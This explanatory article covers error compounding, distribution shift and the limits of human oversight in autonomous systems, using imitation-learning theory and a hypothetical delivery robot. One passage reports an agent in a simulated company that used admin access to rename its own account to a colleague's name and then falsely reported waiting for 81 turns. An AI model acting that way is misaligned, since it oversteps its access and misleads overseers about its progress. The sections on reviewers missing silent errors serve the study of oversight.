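# Error propagation under distribution shift in autonomous decision systems, and how far human oversight limits it

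## What error propagation, distribution shift and human oversight mean

Error propagation occurs when one wrong decision by an autonomous system causes or worsens later ones. It arises when decisions come in sequence and each one changes the situation that the next must handle. Examples of such systems include self-driving cars, programs that adjust a patient's drug dose from hour to hour, and language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. A spam filter mostly does not work this way, because misfiling one message does not change the next. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the difference by distinguishing predictions from actions. Only actions change the environment, and therefore what the system observes later.

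Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training data. Learned systems tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and a mistake can itself expose a system to such inputs. Human oversight is a safeguard against error propagation and distribution shift. A person checks the system's decisions, watches it act or responds to its requests for help, and is supposed to stop a chain of errors before it causes harm.

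### One wrong turning

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels along the pavements of a town. Its makers trained it on recordings of a human operator steering it through the main streets in summer. Each delivery takes about 200 decisions, such as whether to cross or wait, turn left or right, and mount a kerb or look for a lower one.

One January morning, at about the fortieth decision, snow covers half of a sign that sends wheeled traffic to the left. The robot misreads the sign and turns right into a side street with cobbles and parked scooters, unlike anything in the recordings. It mistakes a garage ramp for a crossing point, rolls down it and hits a wall. By the time it has turned round, its estimate of its own position is thirty metres out, so every later turning on the planned route comes in the wrong place. Ten minutes later, it is standing in a goods yard behind a reversing lorry, although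 the snow directly caused only its first mistake.

The rule by which the robot picks an action from what it observes is its *policy*. In the usual notation, as given by Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. (The robot never has access to the full state of the street, only to camera images and the like, so in practice its policy works from observations and perhaps some memory of earlier ones.)

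*Task length*, written $T$, is the number of decisions in the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. So if long runs fail more often than short ones, part of the explanation may be that failures made them long.

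The *step error rate* is the probability that a single decision is wrong, and such a probability always refers to some set of situations. For a policy that learns by imitating an expert, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as

$$\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert's behaviour produces, and $\ell$ can be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's in state $s$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot averages two wrong decisions per delivery, as long as it stays in the kind of street where its makers measured that rate. Nobody has measured the rate in the side street, and it might be 0.02 or 0.3. If early mistakes raise the later error rate in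 this way, total error grows faster than the number of decisions, which is called *compounding error*.

Error propagation is limited by *recovery*, a return to a course that still completes the task safely. In the favourable case Ross and colleagues describe, an expert taking over after a mistake would return within a few steps to roughly the states it would have met anyway. One wrong decision then disrupts only a few steps, whereas without such recovery it may disrupt the rest of the journey. A car can recover quickly from a wrong turn into a side street that rejoins the main road after fifty metres, but arguably not from one onto a one-way ramp into an underground car park. Even where the expert could recover, the learned policy may get stuck, because an operator who never took the wrong turning left no recording of how to get back from it.

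The misread sign was also a *silent error*, a mistake that produces no warning such as a failed check or an alarm. On the depot's screen, the robot's dot kept moving and its battery looked healthy. If the robot had hit the wall at speed, it would have tripped a bumper switch and somebody would have looked. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI systems are similarly quiet and plausible. They offer this as a perspective and don't estimate how common such failures are, but their argument is a reason to look for silent errors.

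### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

Neither the snow nor the side street was in the robot's training data. The snow is an *outside shift*, caused by a change in the world, while the side street is a *self-induced shift*, because the robot's own error led it there. A rough test is whether a competent operator making the same delivery on the same morning would have encountered the same input. The operator would have encountered the snow but not the side street.

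The test needs a qualification, because a system can also change the world around it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term in the title of *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* to describe an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example is content recommendation, where the choice of what to show alters users' preferences or drives some users away. Suppose pedestrians learn that the robot always gives way and start stepping out in front of it. After a few months, even the main street no longer resembles the recordings, and an operator would now meet the bolder pedestrians too. The shift is still self-induced, because it would not have happened without the robot. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) similarly distinguishes between exogenous factors, which disturb the data source from outside, and endogenous feedback from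 the learner's actions.

Researchers do not agree on how to use the term "distributional shift", as Wibowo and colleagues complain. They reserve it for cases where at least one of five mechanisms has changed: the starting conditions, the way the system observes, the way it carries out its policy, the way the world responds to its actions, or the reward. For the robot, examples might be, in the same order, a new depot, a smeared lens, a motor that brakes late, ice on the pavement and a new bonus for punctuality. By their definition, the robot in the side street has undergone no shift, because the town works as it did before and the robot has only reached a part of it that its data do not cover.

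That is a reasonable way to diagnose what went wrong, but the wider sense is more useful for tracing errors, because either way the policy faces inputs it wasn't trained for. The stricter scheme is still useful for judging evidence. None of the published studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped onto it had tested a change in how the system observes or in how it carries out its policy. Across benchmarks and their own small experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the mechanism that changed, so a robot that copes with new street layouts may still fail with a smeared lens.

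Researchers also have an older classification of outside shift, developed for single predictions. Let $X$ be the input, such as an image of a street, and $Y$ the right answer, such as whether the street is open to the robot. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the popular version of this classification.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, so the right answer for any given input does not change. For example, snow whitens the images, but a half-covered no-entry sign still means no entry.

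In *prior probability shift*, also called label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change, while each kind of outcome looks as it always did: $P(Y)$ moves and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Suppose roadworks raise the share of closed streets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Suppose also that orange fencing stands at 80% of closed streets and, for unrelated reasons, at 4% of open ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a fenced street is closed was

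$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.04} \approx 17\%$$

before the roadworks, and the same sum with 0.10 and 0.90 gives about 69% during them. A policy that learned to roll past orange fencing was usually right in training and is now usually wrong, although no individual fence looks any different.

In *concept shift* the relation between input and right answer changes. The council bans robots from the riverside path, and an image that used to mean "go" now means "stop". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind for any learned model, on the ground that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. It is also a natural source of silent errors. The path looks exactly as it did in training, so a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar images has nothing to react to. (Real events mix the kinds: heavy snow changes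 the images and closes more streets as well.)

### Wrong decisions, failed tasks and unsafe actions

The robot can make a wrong decision and still complete the delivery. If it wrongly turns right and corrects itself at the next corner, the parcel arrives a minute late. A failed task and an unsafe action, meaning one that causes or risks serious harm, can each occur without the other.

Wang and colleagues make the separation precise for language-model agents. Task completion means the goal condition holds at the end of the run. "Policy-compliant completion", where a policy is a set of rules the agent must follow, also requires that every action was authorised and that certain conditions held where they applied. "Safe termination" allows an agent to stop or hand the matter to someone else instead, in ways that its specification permits.

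Task success and safety need to be counted separately. Suppose the robot crosses a busy road against the light, forcing a cyclist to brake hard, and still delivers its parcel on time. The trip would be recorded as a success in a log that covers only deliveries. On another day the robot stops at the foot of the garage ramp, switches on its lights and calls the depot, and a van takes the parcel back. The delivery has failed, but nobody was in danger. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example in the middle of a road.

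An agent can fail a task and also leave damage behind. Wang and colleagues describe the log of an agent in a simulated software company. Its job was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two, the renaming and the misdirected message, did the damage. The false name harmed nobody in the simulation, but the same action could well count as unsafe in a real company, where people might send confidential files to the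 renamed account.

### When a person can act

Oversight takes different forms depending on when a person steps in. In *review*, a person checks a proposed decision before it takes effect. For example, a depot worker sees the camera image with the proposed right turn and approves or refuses it. This can stop an error before it does harm, but the worker sees the same half-covered sign as the system, and 200 approvals per delivery might cost more than carrying the parcel by hand. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend basing these checks on risk. The system would carry out low-risk actions alone, a person would confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

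*Monitoring* means watching the system act, with the power to take over. The worker has to notice a problem in time to act on it. This is difficult when an error is silent and shows few signs, or when the worker is watching twelve robots and gives each perhaps a twelfth of their attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can weaken both review and monitoring.

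In *escalation*, the system itself refers a decision to a person. This takes little human attention, but it depends on the robot detecting a problem. At the covered sign, the robot could easily have been wrong with high confidence, and then it would not have requested help. In the side street, where everything was unfamiliar, it might have done so, but the first error had already happened by then.

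*Audit* comes afterwards, when someone reads the logs. It is too late to protect the parcel or the cyclist, but the auditor's findings can be used to change the policy before the rest of the fleet meets the same sign. How much an auditor can learn depends on what was recorded. Kasneci and Kasneci want every executed action to be recorded with the evidence behind it, the indications of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised it. If the log held only the robot's positions, an auditor could see that it turned right but would learn nothing about the sign.

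The *catch rate* is a single measure for the forms of oversight that act during a task. It is the share of a system's errors that a person both notices and repairs in time. A worker who spots the robot behind the lorry but needs twenty seconds to reach the controls may be too late to repair the error.

Some laws now require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override them and stop them in a safe state. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) that this approach assumes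 people can oversee such systems effectively.

Whether human overseers can limit error propagation depends on two empirical quantities: how fast errors grow as a task gets longer and its inputs become less familiar, and how many of those errors a person removes before they do harm.

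## Mathematical results on how errors compound over a sequence of decisions

Long tasks are hard to finish even when errors do not propagate. Suppose that each decision is right with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and that a single wrong decision ruins the task. The chance of completing $T$ decisions is then $p^T$, and the task length that the system completes half the time is

$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

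With $p = 0.99$, the delivery robot makes 100 decisions without a mistake about 37% of the time, and its half-success length is 69 decisions. It completes a full delivery of 200 decisions without a mistake 13% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for any chosen success rate, assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent from one step to the next and that the system never corrects itself. The paper uses the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a lot. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the length of task the system can complete half the time from 69 decisions to 138, and raising it to 0.999 increases that length to 693.

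Either assumption can fail. The step error rate can differ between routes. If the robot never errs on half of its routes and errs 2% of the time on the other half, its average step error rate is still 1%, but it now completes 57% of 100-decision deliveries, and its success rate never drops below 50% however long the deliveries get. The step error rate can also rise during a task, as Sinha and colleagues found in language models whose earlier mistakes remained in the text they were working from. The second assumption, that one error ruins the delivery, is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct a wrong turn at the next corner.

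Errors do not compound in this model, although the probability of success falls exponentially with task length. If each decision is correct with probability $p$, the expected number of wrong decisions in $T$ steps is $T(1-p)$. For $p = 0.99$, that is 1 error in 100 steps and 2 errors in 200. Failing most long tasks is therefore not enough to show that a system's errors propagate, since it may simply have had more chances to fail.

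### The quadratic bound for a policy that copies an expert

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out the worst case when errors propagate. They considered *behaviour cloning*, in which developers train a policy to predict an expert's actions from recordings. The policy's error rate per step, $\epsilon$, is measured in the situations that the expert encounters.

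Let each step cost something between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the step is lost. A wrong decision at step $t$ can put the policy in a situation that the expert never met. Nothing in the training limits its error rate there, so in the worst case it loses that step and every remaining one, $T-t+1$ steps in all. Adding this up over the task gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

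With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, that is about 50 lost steps, against 1 if errors did not propagate. (The sum overcounts somewhat, since a robot that is already lost cannot get lost again. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, weight each step by the probability that the *first* error happens there, $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and with these numbers their version comes to 37.)

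The theorem itself, as Ross and colleagues restate it, is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a task. It lacks the factor of one half because $\epsilon$ is an average over steps, and the mistakes may all come early. A policy that errs only at its first decision, with probability $T\epsilon$, has the same average as one that errs evenly throughout, but each of its mistakes costs the whole task.

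Errors can accumulate even when they sometimes cancel. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A model with a 1% error rate on correct inputs makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it works from its own outputs. The formula behind this figure matches a sequence with two possible values, where a wrong item keeps the later ones wrong until a second error flips them back.

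### Why a learner with only recordings cannot beat it

Ross and Bagnell gave an example that reaches the quadratic bound, but it did not settle whether a better training method could avoid the bound. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example assumes a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ without showing how a learner would arrive at one. A behaviour-cloning learner trained on a single recording of the expert performs perfectly on that example.

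Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well *any* learner can do with $N$ recordings, in a world with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states. They proved that for every learner there is some problem on which its expected shortfall from the expert is at least of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

The reason is that, in the problem they constructed, the learner has a chance of about $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ at each step of being in a state that appears in none of its recordings. It knows neither what the expert would do there nor where its own actions would lead, so it can only guess. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the rest of the argument. The chance of having guessed wrong by step $t$ is about $|\mathcal{S}|t/N$, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the loss at every later step, so the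 sum over all steps grows as $T^2$.

Suppose a town has 50 kinds of street situation and the makers of an autonomous delivery system have 50,000 recordings. In the worst case, the system has around a 0.001 chance of meeting an unrecorded situation at each step. If deliveries become twice as long, the makers need four times as many recordings to keep the performance shortfall the same.

The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert about the states it reaches during its $N$ practice runs. Behaviour cloning already matches the bound when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so queries do not help in the worst case.

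Knowing how the world responds to actions does help. A robot with a reliable street map can plan its way back from a side street even if no operator has shown it how. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) give a method for this setting whose shortfall grows as $T^{3/2}$, and prove that no method can improve on that rate when there are three or more states. Doubling the length of the task then multiplies the shortfall by about 2.8, instead of by 4 as under $T^2$ growth.

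### How recoverability changes the growth rate

All these worst cases depend on mistakes that spoil the rest of the task. Ross and colleagues measure how far a mistake really does so with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy has step error rate $\epsilon$ *in the states that it reaches itself*, then

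$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Their proof compares deliveries that differ only in when an operator takes over from the robot. Suppose the robot makes the first 40 decisions in one delivery and the first 39 in another, with the operator making the rest. The two differ only in who makes the fortieth decision. The robot gets that decision wrong with some probability, and a mistake adds at most $u$ to the number of steps lost. Going from a delivery made entirely by the operator to one made entirely by the robot takes $T$ such comparisons. If the robot's error probability averages $\epsilon$ over the $T$ decisions, the differences add up to at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 5$, $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot loses at most 5 steps more than the operator. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

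In a simple model, the robot goes off course with probability 0.001 at each step and loses every step it spends off course. The table shows how the expected number of lost steps grows under three assumptions about what happens after the robot goes off course.

| Task length $T$ | Each error costs one step | Robot returns with probability 0.1 per step | Robot never returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
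| 200 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 70.5 |

A system that can recover from a mistake loses about ten steps to it on average. Doubling the length of the task roughly doubles the total loss if the system can recover, and nearly quadruples it if it cannot.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition "in the states that it reaches itself". *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a world where each step has cost 0 in one good state and cost 1 in every other state. The expert takes action $a_1$ in the good state and $a_2$ everywhere else. In the easiest version, a single $a_2$ leads straight back to the good state, yet behaviour cloning can still spend on the order of $T^2\epsilon$ steps outside it, because an expert who stays in the good state hardly ever demonstrates $a_2$.

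Recoverability is also hard to satisfy, because $u$ is a maximum. If the robot can reach a ramp into an underground car park, $u$ is large even if the town's thousand side streets are harmless. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that the condition holds only if every suboptimal action does little damage, which is often unrealistic where risks are high.

### DAgger

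DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a training method that Ross and colleagues designed to get a low error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. For the delivery robot, it would work as follows.

1. An operator steers the robot through some deliveries. The makers record each situation with the operator's action and train a first policy on these pairs.
2. The makers let that policy steer and record every situation it gets into, including side streets and garage ramps. In early rounds the operator may still make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in places that a better one would never visit.
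3. For each recorded situation, the operator supplies the action that they would have taken. On the garage ramp this might be "stop and reverse".
4. The makers add these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, with unlimited practice runs in each round, at least one of the policies satisfies

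$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate that the best single policy could have achieved on all the situations gathered, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. If $u$ is small, extra cost grows roughly in proportion to task length. But $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than the old $\epsilon$. A policy that must handle main streets, side streets and ramps has more to learn than one that handles only main streets, and if no available policy can handle all three, $\epsilon_N$ stays high however long training continues.

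This does not contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because the policy cannot recover from mistakes in their hard problem. DAgger helps when recovery is possible and the policy lacks only examples of how to do it. For cases where recovery is impossible, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that a variant of DAgger in which the expert annotates whole runs needs no more data than behaviour cloning. This result improves on an earlier, less favourable analysis.

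DAgger has a safety cost of its own. Someone has to let an unfinished policy act, mistakes included, while the expert supplies labels without being in control. Liu and colleagues add that experts probably label less well when they get no direct feedback from the machine. In their alternative, the expert takes over during training whenever the learner's action would cost more than a threshold $c$. They bound the shortfall by

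$$cT + \delta\epsilon T^2$$

where $\delta$ is the share of steps at which the threshold is exceeded and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the steps where the expert stepped in. With $c = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 7, whereas an expert who controls every step ($c = 0$, $\delta = 1$) brings back the quadratic bound of 100. The ideal rule requires somebody to know how much each action would cost, which is exactly what is hard to judge in an unfamiliar street.

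### No penalty for length, or an exponential one

Two more recent results seem to conflict. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the performance of plain behaviour cloning need not worsen as tasks get longer. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that settle on their own after a disturbance.

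Foster and colleagues study training with the *logarithmic loss*, which rewards a policy for giving high probability to the expert's recorded actions. Developers train language models to predict text in the same way. For an expert who always acts alike in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an allowed chance of failure) the shortfall in total reward is at most

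$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of full-length recordings, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $R$ is the largest possible total reward for a task. The formula does not include task length. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most $0.0085R$. If the only reward is 1 for a delivered parcel, the robot's delivery rate is at most 0.85 percentage points below the operator's, whether a delivery takes a hundred decisions or ten thousand.

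The proof compares whole runs instead of single decisions. The robot and the operator follow the same route until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether it is measured on the robot's runs or the operator's, so the operator's recordings are enough to estimate it. After the first disagreement, the robot can lose at most $R$. The argument never multiplies an error rate by the number of steps remaining.

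The result depends on several conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must contain the expert's own policy.
- The policy must use the same parameters throughout the task, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for every step, there is more to learn as the task gets longer, and the dependence on length returns.
- The total reward must not grow with $T$. If every step brings its own reward, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

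Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds. It fixes the step error rate while $T$ grows, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings, and recordings of longer tasks contain more decisions to learn from. In the example above, a ten-thousand-step delivery has at most a 0.85% chance of containing any disagreement. If the disagreements are spread out, the step error rate is below one in a million. The theorem gives no reason to expect less compounding in a system whose error rate stays at 1% per step.

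The conditions are easy to break. Human operators do not always act the same way, and Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's actions vary, the number of recordings needed can again grow as $T^2$ if every step has its own reward. A robot may also be unable to represent the operator's behaviour, because the operator sees the whole street while the robot gets camera images. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that had less information than their expert and found that behaviour cloning's error depended strongly on task length and DAgger's depended on it less. The paper suggests that this inability may be a more basic cause of compounding than a shortage of data. Labels may also be corrupted, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a case in which the true gap between learner and expert grows with the square root of task length even though the gap measured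 on the noisy labels is fixed.

Simchowitz and colleagues consider actions such as steering angles and motor torques, which can take any value in a range. Their main theorem concerns very well-behaved systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. They nevertheless construct problems in which every smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings can have an error in use of at least the order of

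$$1.05^T \times (\text{error on the expert's recordings})$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help.

They explain the idea with a simplified, one-dimensional machine. Let $x$ be its deviation from the desired position, and let the next deviation be $\xi\rho x$ plus the control input. The learner knows that $\rho$ is 1.05 but does not know whether $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A smooth policy responds to small deviations roughly in proportion, with an input of $kx$. If $k = -1.05$, the input cancels the deviation when $\xi = +1$ but more than doubles its size at each step when $\xi = -1$. No choice of $k$ brings the growth factor below 1.05 in both cases, so a deviation of one millimetre can become 13 centimetres after 100 steps. The learner cannot determine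 the sign of $\xi$ from recordings of an expert who never deviates, because they do not show how the machine responds to a deviation.

This simple machine is unstable when left alone, whereas the theorem's systems are stable, so a policy that did nothing would be safe in them but would not copy the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues build two systems whose recordings look identical, and any smooth policy that copies the recorded behaviour destabilises at least one of them. When they simulated such a system, the error on held-out recordings fell during training while performance in use worsened, and random control inputs did better than every learned policy.

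The two results differ in whether they assume the learner can match the expert's action exactly. When actions are discrete, such as "turn left", a policy trained on enough data can match the expert nearly every time. When they are continuous, a steering angle of 12.31 degrees is a mismatch if the expert chose 12.30. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner can estimate a gently varying function to within about $1/n$ from $n$ noiseless samples, but has zero probability of being exactly right at a new point. If every mismatch counts as an error, the step error rate is 1, and the guarantees of both Ross and Bagnell and Foster and colleagues give no useful bound. How errors compound then depends on how the system responds to small deviations.

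Rounding the steering angles to a grid would make exact matches possible again but would introduce a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, in general, learning from rounded recordings cannot achieve an error below the order of $T$ times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can also grow exponentially in their hard systems.

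Richer policies or richer data offer a better way out. The lower bound for stable systems no longer applies if the policy may react abruptly, use its memory, or vary its randomness with the state. One common technique is *action chunking*, in which the policy plans several actions at once and executes them without looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting where errors can grow as $2^T$ for a policy that uses only the current state, but at most on the order of $(k+1)^{T/k}$ with accurately learned chunks of $k$ actions. For 40 steps and chunks of 8, that is about 59,000 instead of a trillion. A policy that acts on delayed observations gets the same reduction, so in this setting the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states and does not require fewer decisions. (With a variant of DAgger, *Revisiting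 Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests whether reduced compounding is really why long chunks help robots.)

Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no class of policies avoids error growth of $2^T$ in the worst case. But ordinary behaviour cloning of a smooth expert avoids exponential growth when the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path, because such recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections.

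### Adding a shift from outside

The bounds so far cover only self-induced shift. An outside shift such as snow can raise the error rate per step before the robot has made any errors.

The *total variation distance* $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Rajaraman and colleagues use an equivalent definition in their 2021 paper: $d$ is the largest possible gap between the two averages of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the policy errs in a given state is such a quantity. Its average in the changed world can therefore exceed its average in training by at most $d$:

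$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon + d$$

Suppose snow changes the distribution of street situations by $d = 0.05$. An error rate of 0.01 per step can then rise to 0.06. If errors are independent, this increase cuts the half-success length from 69 decisions to 11. If the robot never recovers from a mistake, it loses an average of 84 of 100 steps instead of 37. The error rate may not rise, however, and a policy that ignores snow may do as well as before.

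The same inequality also gives the quadratic bound. By step $t$, the policy has made an earlier mistake with probability at most $(t-1)\epsilon$, so the total variation distance between its situations and the expert's is at most $(t-1)\epsilon$. Its error rate at step $t$ is then at most $\epsilon + (t-1)\epsilon = t\epsilon$, and summing over 100 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives 50.5 again. Self-induced shift therefore grows as the task goes on. Outside shift raises $\epsilon$ itself, and in the worst case that increase is also multiplied by about $T^2/2$. For outside shift, $d$ is the distance between the training data and what a competent operator would meet in the changed world.

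The bound has two serious gaps. First, it does not cover concept shift. When the council bans robots from the riverside path, $d$ is 0, but the robot is now wrong every time it takes the path. Second, it can be too loose. A smeared lens alters every image slightly, so the old and new distributions may share almost no exact images. Then $d$ is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate, even if the policy still makes the right decisions. Total variation distance measures how often inputs differ but does not measure whether the difference matters for the decision.

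### What worst-case bounds leave open

An upper bound shows that error can't grow faster than a certain rate, and a lower bound shows that error does grow at a certain rate on at least one problem. Neither gives the probability that a particular robot or software agent resembles the worst case. The hard problems in these proofs are tiny artificial environments, or pairs of systems designed to look identical in the recordings. They show that no general guarantee can exist without further assumptions, but not that deployed systems usually fail this way.

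One of Foster and colleagues' experiments uses a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the kind of control problem for which Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially. Even so, the learned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk when rewards were scaled so that the total did not depend on length. One simulated walker doesn't show that compounding is rare. Foster and colleagues think that instability in behaviour cloning and benefits from DAgger-style training probably do occur in practice, and that the assumptions used in theory are often too coarse to explain when.

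Many bounds are also too loose to use for prediction. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, Ross and Bagnell's theorem permits the loss of all 100 steps of the task. *Projected Distillation* (2026) similarly compares a bound for language-model training with the maximum possible loss. The bound is informative for small edits to the model's answers, but for full rewrites it is an order of magnitude above that maximum. To forecast losses, an engineer would need to know the error rate in unfamiliar situations and the loss from the worst reachable mistake, and recordings of normal operation contain little information about either.

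The cost in these theorems is a poor measure of harm. The quadratic bound caps the cost of each step at 1, so a vehicle that stops needlessly in a side street for ten minutes can accumulate a far higher total cost than one that hits a cyclist.

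## Calculating how much error a human reviewer can remove

A person who corrects some of a system's wrong decisions before they take effect lowers its step error rate. Let $e$ be the step error rate without review and $c$ the catch rate. A share $1-c$ of the errors gets past the reviewer, so if a single remaining error ruins the task, the chance of completing $T$ decisions is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^T$$

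This is the formula $p^T$ again with a higher $p$, and it still treats errors as independent. The table applies it to a delivery of 100 decisions, using illustrative rates rather than measured ones.

| Conditions | $e$ | $c$ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no review | 0.01 | 0 | 37% |
| Familiar, with review | 0.01 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Unfamiliar, no review | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Unfamiliar, reviewer as good as before | 0.05 | 0.8 | 37% |
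| Unfamiliar, reviewer worse as well | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3% |

If snow makes errors five times as common, a reviewer who still catches 80% of them only brings the robot back to the success rate it had in good weather without a reviewer. Restoring the 82% success rate it had in good weather with a reviewer would require catching 96% of errors. Even 80% may be too high an estimate, since Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent errors.

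Review also limits error propagation. A robot that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step ($e = 0.01$) and never recovers from one loses an average of 37 of its 100 steps. A reviewer who stops 80% of the mistakes before the robot acts on them reduces the average loss to about 9 steps.

### Shared blind spots

Snow can also make the depot worker worse at catching the robot's errors, because the worker sees the half-covered sign only through the robot's camera. The worker is then least likely to notice an error where the robot is most likely to make one.

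Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this, based on a model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the system errs in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the reviewer misses such an error. If the two are otherwise independent, the share of decisions that end up wrong is

$$\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,m)$$

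The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both the system and the reviewer. This can happen even between people who work separately. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent.

Suppose 80% of street situations are clear and 20% are unclear. The robot errs in 0.25% of the clear ones and 4% of the unclear ones, an average of 1%. The worker misses 5% of errors in clear situations and 80% in unclear ones, an average of 20% over all situations. If the robot's makers tested the worker by planting errors at random across all situations, they would measure a catch rate of 80%. But 80% of the robot's own errors occur in unclear situations, so the worker catches only 35% of all the robot's errors. The chance of completing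 100 decisions without an uncaught error is 52%, not the 82% that the test would imply.

If snow raises the share of unclear situations from 20% to 60%, the step error rate rises to 2.5%, the catch rate falls to 23%, and the success rate drops to 14%. This happens even though neither the robot nor the worker has got worse at handling either kind of situation.

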